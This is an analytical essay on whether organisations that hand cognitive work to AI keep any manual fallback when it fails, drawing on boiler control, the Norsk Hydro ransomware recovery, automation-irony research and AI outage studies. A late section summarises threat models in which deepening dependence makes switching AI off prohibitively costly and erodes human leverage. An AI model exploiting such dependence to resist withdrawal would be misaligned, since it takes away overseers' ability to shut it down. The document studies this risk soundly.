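# The argument that cognitive work delegated to AI has no natural degraded mode

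## What a degraded mode is and how older automation came to have one

A degraded mode is a planned way of continuing a service at lower speed, volume or quality after part of the system behind it fails. Power grids, hospitals and factories all have them, because equipment eventually breaks. Much of the automation of the twentieth century needed little extra preparation to have one, because people had done the job by hand before the machine arrived and could do it by hand again, more slowly, when the machine stopped. The argument that cognitive work delegated to AI has no natural degraded mode starts from a contrast with that history. On this view, an organisation that hands its reading, drafting, planning and judging to AI systems has no comparable fallback when those systems go down or stop being trustworthy.

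The argument is that an organisation that delegates cognitive work to AI has no fallback by default. The organisation may still be able to build one if it commits the resources, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

A fallback is whatever takes over when the normal system fails, whether people, another machine or a safe stop. A hospital's diesel generator, for example, is the fallback for the mains supply. Manual reversion is a fallback in which people do by hand what the machine did, as when a café's till fails and the staff add up bills on a notepad. A safe stop ends the service in a condition that harms nobody, as when a gas hob with a flame-failure device shuts off its gas after the flame blows out. A safe stop is a fallback but not a degraded mode, because the service does not continue.

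A car's narrow spare wheel is a degraded mode because it gets the driver home, though at reduced speed. Somebody had to design it, find room for it in the boot and pay for it. The café's notepad arithmetic, by contrast, is a natural degraded mode, meaning one left over from how people did the work before automation, so nobody had to build it separately. It also lowers throughput, the number of cases or tasks completed per unit of time. If the queue grows too long, the café may take hot food off the menu. This is load shedding, which means deliberately dropping or postponing less important work so that the rest can continue.

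### The boiler and the hand valve

An industrial steam boiler needs water added as fast as it boils away. If the steam drum (the upper vessel) holds too little water, the tubes may run dry and burn through. If it holds too much, liquid water leaves with the steam and causes trouble downstream. *Boiler Water Level Control System Example*, a chapter of a textbook on industrial instrumentation, describes three instruments, all powered by compressed air, that control the water level automatically.

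The first is a transmitter, which measures the water level and converts it to an air pressure between 3 and 15 pounds per square inch (psi). In the chapter's more realistic calibration, the transmitter covers only the middle of the drum, where 3 psi means 40 percent full, 9 psi means 50 percent and 15 psi means 60 percent. A controller receives this pressure and compares it with a setpoint, the target level entered by a human operator. The controller then sends its own pressure, also between 3 and 15 psi, to a valve on the feedwater line. The valve is shut at 3 psi and fully open at 15 psi.

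Suppose the setpoint is 50 percent and the factory suddenly draws more steam. The level drops to 45 percent, the transmitter's signal falls from 9 psi to 6, and the controller opens the valve until the level recovers. The valve then settles at a wider opening than before, because the boiler is now losing water faster. An operator who took over would need some skill to find that new position, but would have only one level gauge to watch and one valve to adjust.

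Engineers would call this a bounded control loop, which means measuring a few known quantities, comparing them with targets and adjusting a few known controls. Its opposite is open-ended judgment, such as deciding whether to settle a lawsuit, where the relevant facts, the options and the standard of success are not all fixed in advance.

The controller has a manual mode, in which the operator sets the valve position directly and the controller makes no corrections, though its faceplate still shows the water level. The chapter compares this to switching off the cruise control in a car. If the transmitter itself fails, the operator can't rely on the faceplate, but a boiler also has a gauge glass, a tube in which the water stands at the same height as in the drum. *Gauge Glass Replacement*, a page from a boiler maintenance manual, instructs the operator to put the feedwater bypass on manual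 operation and promptly look for the source of the failure if the water level moves from its normal position.

The loop can even run with almost no instruments. MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates "a simple control system" with two people filling a tank. One stands on top with a dipstick and tells the other, on the ground at the feed valve, when to start closing it.

### What made it possible to go back

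Several conditions had to be met before an operator could take back control of the boiler. These conditions are distinct, because a system can fail to meet one and still meet all the others.

1. The same task had once been in human hands. *Boiler Controls*, another training page, lists manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation as alternative ways of running an auxiliary boiler. The aim and the physical actions stay the same in all of them.
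2. There were few variables, so one person could keep the whole state of the process in mind.
3. There was a written procedure, or at least one short enough to write down.
4. The hand controls were still there. Knowing how far to open a valve is useless if the valve no longer has a handle.
5. A lower rate was tolerable. An attendant will hold the level less steadily than the controller does and can look after fewer boilers, but the plant can live with that for a while.
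6. The failure was plain to see. A wrong level shows in the glass. With silent degradation, in which a system keeps answering on time while its answers get worse, nobody has a reason to take over.

Hardly any of this began as a safeguard against the failure of automation. The textbook chapter says boilers have a manual mode because operators need it for startup and shutdown, and technicians need it to find faults. Operators had the skill because they, or the people who taught them, had fed boilers by hand for a living. All of this also turned out to be useful when the automatic controller failed. The fallback was natural in the sense that people inherited it from earlier practice, and it took no extra work because that work had already been done for other reasons.

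Not all older automation could fall back on manual operation so easily (air traffic control and airline systems are harder cases), and even boilers have been moving away from it. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011) notes a significant increase in unmanned boilers, mainly because of more reliable electronic controls. At an unmanned boiler, the gauge glass and the valve may work perfectly, but nobody is there to use them. The fallback in the first minutes is a safe stop, in which a low-water cutoff shuts down the burner.

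### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Manual reversion can also work for a whole company. Early on March 19, 2019, ransomware (software that encrypts files so that attackers can charge for the key) spread through the network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with some 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Hydro isolated all its plants that day and switched to manual operation as far as it could. Its power stations and its bauxite and alumina operations ran as normal, and its Norwegian smelters and its remelting plants also kept running normally, but with more manual work than usual. Two business areas further down the production chain had trouble: Rolled Products and, above all, Extruded Solutions, which pushes heated aluminium through shaped dies to make things like window frames. Plants there could not connect to their production systems, and several stopped.

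Two days later, Hydro's *Update on cyber attacks March 21* reported that Extruded Solutions was running at about 50 percent of normal capacity and that the company was also using stock to keep deliveries going. On March 26, Hydro (2019) reported 70 to 80 percent across three of its units, while a fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill. By March 28, the three units averaged 80 to 85 percent and Building Systems had reached 40 to 50 percent (Hydro, *Update on cyber attack March 28*, 2019).

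Claims Journal (2019) reported that on April 5 Hydro described most of its production as normal or nearly so, while reporting, billing and invoicing still lagged. Hydro also postponed its full first-quarter results to June. Delaying the accounts while production continued is a mild case of load shedding. Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) shows that extrusion sales for the quarter fell 8 percent from a year earlier, from 362,000 tonnes to 333,000, though the company had planned part of that fall before the attack.

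Most factories could physically go on working because their machinery had no direct link to the group's IT platform, as two Hydro executives explained in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. But they had no customer lists or order books. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes the plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, where software normally kept track of orders and told workers which die to take off the shelf. Hydro has more than 50,000 dies, and without the orders, the technicians didn't know what to make. Staff phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text or to personal email accounts. The plant manager set up old computers from storage, bought most of the printers and paper at the local office-supply store, and had the idle sales staff put on safety gear and carry the printed sheets to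 the factory floor.

Elsewhere in the group, people searched wastepaper baskets for printouts. The exception was the factory in Lichtervelde, Belgium, which carried on more or less as usual. Its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed out all the orders every Monday morning to keep in a ring binder.

The binder worked because it shared nothing with the platform. Elsewhere, the order records went down at the same time as the email that might have replaced them and the printers that might have put them on paper. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a system and its backup fail together because they share a cause or a part. Hydro's power stations escaped for a similar reason, since Norwegian emergency rules require their systems to be separate from the company's IT.

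Accounts differ a little on whose knowledge kept the plants running. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communication, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that some machines "had been so thoroughly automated that nobody in the workforce had experience" of running them by hand, and that retired employees came back and offered theirs. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, describes the returning retirees as people who knew the old paper system. That article was written for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. BloombergQuint reports that pensioners printed and sorted orders at the Magnor plant in Norway. Molland would not go as far as the headlines that said pensioners saved the company, and that seems right. They clearly helped at some plants, but the lines at others had to stop, according to the BBC's *How a ransomware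 attack cost one firm £45m*.

Hydro's *Annual report 2019* (2020) estimates the cost of the cyberattack at NOK 650 to 750 million and records NOK 216 million of insurance compensation for 2019. According to the report, the business areas outside Extruded Solutions maintained normal production through "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". Hydro's later web page *Cyber attack* raises the total to around NOK 800 million, or roughly $90 million. That is about half a percent of Hydro's 2019 revenue, but nearly a quarter of its underlying operating profit for the year.

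Hydro successfully reverted to manual work, and most of the conditions from the boiler example held. People had extruded aluminium before there were computers. The ransom note on every screen made it obvious that something was wrong. Customers would accept late deliveries, though perhaps not for long. Most of the group worked manually for six to eight weeks, and some executives feared that the backlog of orders would sink the company.

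This is a less pure case of a *natural* degraded mode than it first looks, because people had deliberately put in place a good part of what worked: the binder, the separate power-station systems, the independent backups from which the company rebuilt its network, and the emergency drills. On some machines, the fourth condition no longer held. Molland concluded that the factories had in places removed "a few too many buttons" and that it made sense to put some manual controls back, but controls reinstalled for the next crisis are also a fallback the company has built.

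### Skill that runs out

The discovery that no employee could run certain machines by hand had a well-known explanation, published 36 years earlier. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a psychologist at University College London, examined process plants and flight decks where a human operator was supposed to watch the automatic controls and take over in abnormal conditions. Bainbridge's objection came from within the older tradition of automation, and it applies directly to the operator at the boiler.

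Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a minimum of actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skill fades without use, especially the sense of how hard to push and when. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a controller may therefore now be an inexperienced one. On the boiler, that operator opens the valve too far, sees the level rise past the mark, closes it too far, and can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the correction. The operator also has to take over when the process is already going wrong, which takes more skill than running it on an ordinary day.

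Knowledge fades in much the same way. People recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching does not replace that. Operating a plant also takes a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, a feel for what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to pick it up. An operator called in by an alarm has to act without it.

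A fallback that depends on manual skill can also be lost as operators are replaced. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated systems of the day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". Suppose a plant automates all at once, and each year one operator in twenty leaves and is replaced by a newcomer who has only known the automatic plant. After 14 years, fewer than half the operators have ever run it by hand, and after 30 years, about a fifth have. The veterans who remain have not kept in practice either. An inherited fallback can therefore be lost without anyone deciding to give it up, and with no visible sign until it is needed.

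Bainbridge also casts doubt on two of the other conditions. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Automation can also hide the signal that should prompt the operator to step in. If a boiler tube starts to leak slowly, a good controller will open the feedwater valve a little wider to keep the water level steady, so the gauge looks normal until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge therefore argues that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

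Bainbridge still recommended fallbacks. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where it is not, as with an aircraft in the air, operators need to stay in practice, either by controlling the process themselves for a short period in every shift or by using a simulator. For failures that unfold within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. People have to design all of these fallbacks and then maintain them. This may take the most effort with the best automation, because operators who rarely need to step in get the least practice.

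Manual skills have also faded in software. Compilers began writing machine-level code for programmers decades ago, and Reed points out in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk to software engineers, that most programmers no longer write any assembly language. Still, people once did, and there are books about it. Colyer, in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's 1983 paper, observes that Bainbridge assumed people had previously done every automated task, whereas many present systems were "born automated". Those systems never had a manual operator whose skill could fade.

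## The argument that delegated judgment has no such mode

Some systems were automated from the start, but until very recently people did most of the work that organisations now hand to AI, such as writing tenders, settling insurance claims and reviewing code. Anyone who argues that this work has no natural degraded mode therefore has to explain why people can't simply go back to doing it.

No single text makes the whole case. Parts of it appear in papers on bank regulation, automation policy and catastrophic risk, and in some trade journalism. The plainest statement of the full contrast between earlier automation and AI is in Cribworks, a business newsletter that carries little authority. According to the newsletter, earlier automation made experienced people faster but left judgment and the handling of exceptions to them, so when a system failed, they could slow down and do the work manually.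 AI takes over the judgment itself, and organisations then stop needing the people who had it. Nobody designed the human fallback, which was "a byproduct of how work used to be done", and organisations lose it without planning to.

In the newsletter's scenario, a team has 72 hours to write a bid for a contract, and its AI platform goes down 48 hours in. The manual instructions are 14 months old and refer to a technical writer who has left. Three of the five references from past projects are in a format that only the platform can open. The expert who used to write the technical section hasn't written one from scratch for over a year, and the junior staff never have. The platform comes back four hours before the deadline, and the team barely submits in time.

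CIO's *When the AI goes dark* (2026), an article by an outside contributor, states most of the argument in one sentence. After a database outage, employees can return to manual processes they remember, but AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) do work that people may no longer know how to do, or may be unable to do at the necessary scale. Lost knowledge and excessive volume are separate problems.

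### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can take over from a failed machine without special preparation only if the task is bounded, they know a procedure for it, and there are enough of them.
2. AI takes over open-ended judgment.
3. AI leaves behind no procedure that people could follow in its place.
4. AI works at volumes that people cannot match.
5. Therefore, an organisation that delegates cognitive work to AI inherits no degraded mode.

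The first premise is wrong about boundedness, though if it were right, any one of the next three would be enough to reach the conclusion. Suppose a small company uses an AI system to advise on whether to settle the half-dozen lawsuits it faces each year, and the lawyers who used to give that advice still work there. The advice takes open-ended judgment, yet the company has the lawyers as an inherited fallback, because people exercised such judgment for a very long time without machines.

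So premise 2 is not enough to support the conclusion by itself, but it makes premise 3 more likely. A boiler attendant's job can be written down in a page or two, whereas much of a lawyer's skill is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and which tends to be lost when they leave.

Premise 3 would be enough by itself, provided "procedure" includes what people know as well as what is written down. If nobody knows how to do the work, people can't handle even one case a week. This can also happen with bounded work that doesn't involve AI, as Hydro found with the machines that no current employee could run by hand.

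Premise 4 would suffice too, but it needs a correction. People need only reach the lowest rate that the service can tolerate after load shedding, not match the machine's rate. *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly*, an opinion piece in American Banker, notes that HSBC uses AI to analyse hundreds of millions of transactions a month for signs of financial crime. Clerks with a perfect checklist could examine some of these. Whether that counts as a degraded mode depends on whether, and for how long, the bank could delay the rest or let them through unexamined.

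Premises 3 and 4 are logically independent, since a firm might have plenty of staff who have forgotten the work, or only a few who remember it perfectly. In practice both are often true, because a firm that dismisses its experienced staff loses both workers and knowledge of the work.

Dropping boundedness as a requirement would repair the argument. To have manual work as a natural fallback, an organisation needs enough people who still know how to do the work to keep the service above its minimum acceptable rate. Delegating the work to AI tends to remove the skills, the staff, or both.

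### The boiler and the claims desk

A hypothetical home insurer has replaced most of its claims handlers with AI agents. A customer reports a burst pipe and sends photographs and a plumber's invoice. The agents read the policy, which covers a sudden burst but not a leak that has gone on for months, and decide which of the two happened. They judge whether the invoice looks inflated, then pay, refuse or send an inspector. One morning the agents stop, leaving a few human supervisors who had been kept on to deal with complaints.

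The first condition in the boiler example was that people had once done the same task. The claims desk meets it, because handlers settled burst-pipe claims long before AI. But the desk may meet it less well each year if the insurer uses the agents for checks that no handler ever made, such as comparing each invoice with all the others from the same plumber.

The boiler attendant also had few variables to watch, so one person could learn fairly quickly to take over the whole boiler. The claims desk has no such short list, because the deciding fact may be a stain in the corner of a photograph or a customer's remark about having been on holiday. Handlers still coped, because each had to understand only one claim at a time.

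The insurer's written procedure will be a claims manual that lists the forms to collect and the sum above which a manager has to sign. It probably won't teach a newcomer to recognise a slow leak from a photograph. The agents may have recorded a reason for every decision, which would help, but staff would still have to work out how to apply those reasons to new claims.

The equivalent of the valve handle is a screen where a person can open a claim, see what the customer sent and release a payment. If the insurer rebuilt its software around the agents, that screen may no longer exist, or it may depend on the same AI service. The only record of half-finished claims may be in the agents' working notes. Hydro's technicians had a similar problem when their presses worked but they had no order lists.

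The desk can manage at a lower rate for a while by postponing less urgent claims. A family living in a hotel needs an answer this week, while somebody with a damp carpet can wait. But the few remaining supervisors would soon have a long queue even of urgent claims.

The last condition was that the failure be easy to see. A complete stoppage is easy to see, but silent degradation, such as agents paying claims they should refuse, is not.

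The desk mainly lacks people, and the reason is economic. The boiler's manual mode cost little extra to keep and needed only one attendant. The insurer's manual mode needed a whole department, whose wages were a large part of what the AI was supposed to save. An insurer that kept every handler in practice could revert on the first morning, however open-ended the judgment, but it would be paying for both the handlers and the AI. This seems a better explanation of why delegated work loses its fallback than anything about the nature of judgment.

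### Real and fake fallbacks

The central claim of *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on AI in regulated financial firms, is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A control is a measure that actually reduces a risk, so if the insurer has a continuity plan that says staff will process claims by hand, the plan alone would not count. Firms routinely cite human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if the fallback has staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to stay able. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" if the firm has dismantled the old manual process or let it deteriorate.

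Shelby sorts a firm's uses of AI by what would happen if the AI disappeared. A use is *substitutable* if the firm could switch to another model or provider within acceptable time and effort. It is *degradable* if the service could continue in a reduced form or without AI, for instance by hand or by fixed rules, without exceeding the firm's limit on disruption. It is *irreducible* if the service would stop without the AI. A use whose fallback would not work in practice is also irreducible, however the firm has classified it in its risk register.

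One of Shelby's examples of a degradable use is an AI assistant that answers routine customer queries at a firm whose staffed contact centre could still handle the volume. The danger is that managers will be tempted to shrink the contact centre, and nothing will visibly break when they do. In another example, a firm replaces a rules engine, software that applies fixed written rules, with a machine-learning model that monitors payments. If the firm has scrapped the rules engine and has no other way to monitor payments without AI, the use is irreducible. If it keeps a set of rules in reserve, the use is degradable. The classification depends a great deal on what the firm kept, and the fallback may be older software instead of a person.

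A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, makes a similar distinction. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* calls a fallback real if the organisation has set the conditions under which AI must hand back control, operators know who can switch the AI off, staff have practised switching to manual work, and managers have watched a team keep the system within safe limits without AI. A fake fallback exists in slide decks and rests on the assumption that "we'll just switch to manual". The post proposes a test: "could this institution run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week?" The phrases "under stress" and "this week" rule out plans that need a quiet period or time to rehire.

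The post describes an imaginary drill at a chemical plant. For three years, AI has been choosing settings and sorting alarms for a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. When its recommendations become erratic, the operators switch it off. They expect to steady the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes considerably longer, partly because newer staff don't know the normal manual settings. One junior operator has seen the column run without the AI only in training slides.

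The drill is invented, so it isn't evidence of how long a real team would need. A distillation column is also much more like a boiler than a claims desk, because it has gauges, known controls and independent emergency systems that can stop it safely without the AI. The example mostly repeats Bainbridge's point that operators lose skill when automation works well, and it gives little support to the idea that open-ended judgment is a special case.

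The criteria in Shelby and the forum post also concern only whether an organisation has a working fallback, not how it got one. A plant that passed the 72-hour test after years of drills would meet both without having a natural degraded mode.

### Keeping the output and losing the recovery

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that AI's output hides from managers that they are giving up their fallback. Because the work looks plausible, managers conclude that AI has replaced the underlying ability, and they stop hiring. Rohde calls this *masking*. *Erosion* follows more slowly, as fewer juniors learn the trade and fewer seniors remain who know why things are the way they are. Firms that do this "may preserve throughput while losing recovery capacity".

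Rohde's paper takes its evidence from other people's work, mostly on software, and some of it is out of date. It relies on a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools while believing the tools had sped them up. AI has become much better at programming since then, so the suggestion that its output merely looks competent is less convincing. The point about recovery still holds, because a firm can lose its ability to cope without AI even if the AI is excellent.

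Excellent AI may make this worse. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses an automated checker to find errors and has to decide how much to spend on keeping its human checkers in practice. Under the conditions it studies, a better automated checker reduces the benefit of extra human skill while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on skill. In its numerical illustration, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3 percent of errors, and one with a weaker checker detects 86.8 percent. When the checkers first fail, detection falls to 21.5 percent in the first organisation and 75 percent in the second. The gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods, because retraining starts at once.

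These figures come from assumed parameters, so they show what could happen but not how often. But nobody in the model is careless or deceived. The managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it, because practice costs money every day and the checker seldom fails.

Gan and Gan also show why a plan to retrain people after a failure is not enough. Suppose an organisation always needs at least 1 unit of skill, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training takes effect. It must then start with 1.372 units to have 1 unit left in the last period before the training takes effect. According to *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, "the absence of the system does not restore the human capacity it displaced", although organisations often believe that their old capabilities will return once they remove an AI system.

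A fallback can also disappear through a series of small decisions. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from the AI lab of the bank Santander, points out that a firm may automate several tasks, each safe to automate alone, and end up with a process nobody can run by hand. The paper calls the accumulated risk *automation debt* and measures it by the share of a process's working time that the firm has automated. Its protocol issues a warning at 80 percent, unless a regulator requires a person at some step.

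The same protocol scores each role from 0 to 1 for how much resilience the bank would lose by automating it, and recommends keeping the human if the score is 0.70 or higher. One example is a loan-approval role that has no manual fallback, can tolerate 24 hours of downtime and has three other systems depending on it. It scores about 0.61, below the threshold, although in a British version of the role the protocol keeps a human supervisor because of regulatory risk. The weights reflect a consensus within the lab, and another institution could choose stricter ones. Still, even a protocol designed to protect human roles treats a missing fallback as one drawback among others, which a firm may reasonably decide to accept.

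### Three conclusions of different strength

People who make this argument can mean any of three things by it.

- **No fallback comes free.** An organisation that delegates cognitive work to AI can't count on having inherited one.
- **Most organisations have no fallback today.**
- **Nobody can build one.**

The repaired premises support the first of these, though not always immediately. A firm that adopted AI last spring and still employs everyone who did the work before has a natural degraded mode for now. It will lose that mode as those people leave or forget how to do the work, unless it pays to keep them in practice. Work that only AI has ever done, or that has grown far beyond what people ever handled, has no natural degraded mode from the start.

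The second conclusion is a factual claim about organisations, and the premises can't settle it, because organisations may have built a fallback that the work does not naturally have. The evidence for it is suggestive at best. The contributor to CIO reports that in years of conversations with executives, nobody raised disaster recovery for AI. American Banker observes that banks' continuity plans list manual reviews and fallback queues, and asks whether these would work in practice. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, finds that existing continuity rules do not require organisations to be able to deliver a service without AI, and proposes a duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain essential services when AI fails.

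Shelby reads the British financial rules more strictly. On this reading, firms must already keep disruption to important services within set limits, whether the failed component is an AI model or a database. Both readings could be right, because a bank might stay within its limits by switching to another AI provider and still be unable to do any of the work by hand.

Some evidence also counts against the second conclusion. Shelby cites a survey published in November 2024 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which about three quarters of British financial firms were using AI but described only a small fraction of their uses as fully autonomous. According to the forum post, AI in the chemical plants studied mostly advises operators or sits on top of older control systems. Delegation has probably gone further since 2024, but nobody in this literature has counted how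 many organisations could pass the 72-hour test.

The third conclusion does not follow, and most of the argument's own proponents reject it. Shelby tells firms to fund and exercise their fallbacks, and CIO's contributor recommends simulating an AI outage every quarter. Gan and Gan point to American nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep their licences active. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues describe manual fallbacks as recoverable at high operational cost. But they also call the loss of tacit knowledge irreversible, and a manual fallback for lending decisions would need that knowledge, so the paper may be too optimistic about recovering fallbacks or too pessimistic about recovering knowledge.

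Volume comes closest to supporting the third conclusion. No bank will employ enough clerks to read hundreds of millions of transactions a month. A bank therefore could not hand all of the work, as it now stands, back to people, but it could still switch to another machine, fall back on simpler rules or safely stop some services.

### Why it matters for withdrawing AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It describes a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and argues that these systems serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thought. Earlier technology automated narrow tasks, whereas AI competes with people across cognitive work in general, too fast and on too large a scale for them to oversee. A society that can't function without AI can't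 credibly threaten to withdraw it. A government could order a shutdown, but if payments and hospitals would stop as well, few people would expect the order to last. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive" as dependence deepens, and compares AI to a power grid.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes the worry more exact with a model in which a bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if cooperation ended. Suppose people's standard of living was 100 before AI and would be 60 if they ended cooperation now. They would do better to accept 70 than to walk away, even though 70 is well below what they had before. Mohseni attributes the drop from 100 to 60 to conflict and to competition for land, energy and materials, but losing the ability to do one's own work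 would have the same effect. People can still hold out for more if the AI depends on what they supply, or if they can impose large enough losses on it. The same reasoning applies if AI has no goals of its own and remains a tool, because the other party is then whoever controls it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that people may be able to stop an AI system and yet be under heavy pressure to keep it running. They focus on whether people can reverse the delegation in practice, since a formal right to withdraw does not guarantee that they can. They add that tested fallbacks can make withdrawal easier, so a society's bargaining position would depend partly on how many of its institutions had them.

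## The reply that people can take the work back

Until about 2022, people did most of the work that organisations now delegate to AI, and many of those people still have the same jobs. If the AI stops, they can go back to doing the work themselves. On this reply, an organisation that loses AI returns to its earlier output, which is well above zero, and it already knows it can survive at that level.

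Suppose ten analysts used to write 100 reports a month and now write 200 with AI. If the AI disappears tomorrow, and all ten are still there and still practiced at writing reports without it, the firm goes back to 100. That is half its current output. Hydro's extrusion business was also running at about half its normal rate two days after the cyberattack. Nobody had to build the analysts' fallback, so the reply contradicts even the weaker claim that a fallback exists only if someone builds it.

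The less AI speeds people up, the less time they lose when it becomes unavailable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), which describes the METR trial that Rohde relies on, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, so taking it away would have saved them time. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought that AI was probably speeding programmers up. In its second trial, the programmers who came back from the first took 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. If the 18 percent estimate is right, they would have needed about 22 percent more time without AI. They would probably lose more time if they had to give up today's AI. But even a programmer whom AI makes five times faster can go back to their old speed without it, at least for a while.

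### Italy without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Economists looked for the ban's effects in data from GitHub, the largest website where programmers store and share code, because GitHub records what each user does and when.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used a difference-in-differences design. They measured the change among Italian programmers after the ban and subtracted the change over the same days in Austria and France, which had no ban. They needed this comparison because Easter was approaching and people may have been slowing down anyway. The difference is the effect of the ban, provided that Italian programmers would otherwise have changed in the same way as those in Austria and France.

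Their main measure was releases, which are versions of a program packaged for other people to download. On an average day, about 24 in every 1,000 users who listed an employer or other organisation published one. From the last Monday and Tuesday before the ban to the first Monday and Tuesday after it, that figure rose by about 2 in the comparison countries and fell by about 10 in Italy. The difference of 12 is half of 24, which is the basis for the draft's headline finding that output fell by around 50 percent. The effect disappeared over the next three business days. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the programmers had probably lost time finding ways around the ban.

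Releases are rare, though, and broader counts of activity showed no significant change even in the first two days. Users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

The two economists have since replaced this draft, so its 50 percent figure should no longer be quoted as the finding. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) cover over 36,000 users, add Spain to the comparison countries, and compare four working days before the ban with four after it. They find that the ban had no significant effect on output overall, but it affected less and more experienced users in opposite ways. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, treated as less experienced, became about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Users with older accounts produced about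 as much as before but closed fewer issues, which are bug reports and requests. About 20 in 1,000 of them closed one on an average day, and the ban reduced this by about 8, a result that barely passes a lenient significance test. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't recognise as faulty.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) contradict the revision in a third analysis, *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and counted new projects, code changes and proposed changes. They found that Italian output was 6.4 percent lower during the ban, and that beginners lost the most. The longer window may explain part of the disagreement, since four days is a short time in a software project. The disagreement matters little to whether people can take the work back, because even on these figures the workforce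 kept about 94 percent of its output, which is a very good degraded mode.

But the ban was an easy test. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so hardly anyone had had time to forget how to work without it. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as the programmer types, and the chatbots Claude and Bard were still available, and anyone with a virtual private network could get around the block. The ban also came before coding agents, which write and test whole changes by themselves, so an Italian programmer who lost ChatGPT in 2023 lost a source of advice but was still writing most of the code.

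### Four days without a chatbot

A small study in South Korea shows in more detail what people do when they have to manage without AI. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people who used chatbots many times a day to stop for four working days and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. The final sample was ten people: six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher.

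Some participants asked other people for help, though they had come to see this as a burden on others, and two found it more useful than the AI. They went back to search engines and found thinking of keywords surprisingly tiring. They also accepted lower quality. One student stopped polishing English emails to a professor after deciding they didn't need to be perfect. The English teacher rearranged work or stayed late. Others put tasks off until the study was over or gave them up. In effect, they improvised a degraded mode that included some load shedding.

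One undergraduate had no earlier way of working to return to, having never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT. The student doubted that it was possible and had little wish to learn. The junior developer said that habitual copying and pasting produces "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

Ten volunteers can show that these responses occur, but not how common they are. Oh and colleagues chose people who already depended heavily on chatbots, so the group probably had more trouble than average. The 200 diary entries don't measure how often people missed the AI either, because participants had to write at least five a day, and ten people writing five a day for four days makes exactly 200.

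Other features of the study made the four days easier than a real outage. The participants knew when they would get their chatbots back, so postponing a task did them little harm. Their colleagues and classmates could still use AI. The undergraduate who couldn't code alone would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week, and other people with urgent work may have stayed away for the same reason.

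### Losing a coding agent

The closest recent equivalent of the Italian ban came in June 2026, when a US export control directive made Anthropic withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked the pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) of 297 programmers who had used it. Among requests where a Claude model was named, 82 percent listed Fable 5 while it was available. During the suspension, fewer than 1 percent did, and about three quarters listed Opus 4.8, a somewhat weaker model. The programmers opened 5.0 requests per person per day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out and 5.2 after it returned. The share of requests that projects accepted within a week hardly changed.

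This steady output is weak evidence that people can take the work back, because hardly any of them tried; they switched to another AI instead. They had also had access to Fable 5 for only three days when it was withdrawn, too short a time to come to depend on it. A proper test would take every coding agent away from a team that had relied on them for a year or two, and nobody seems to have run one.

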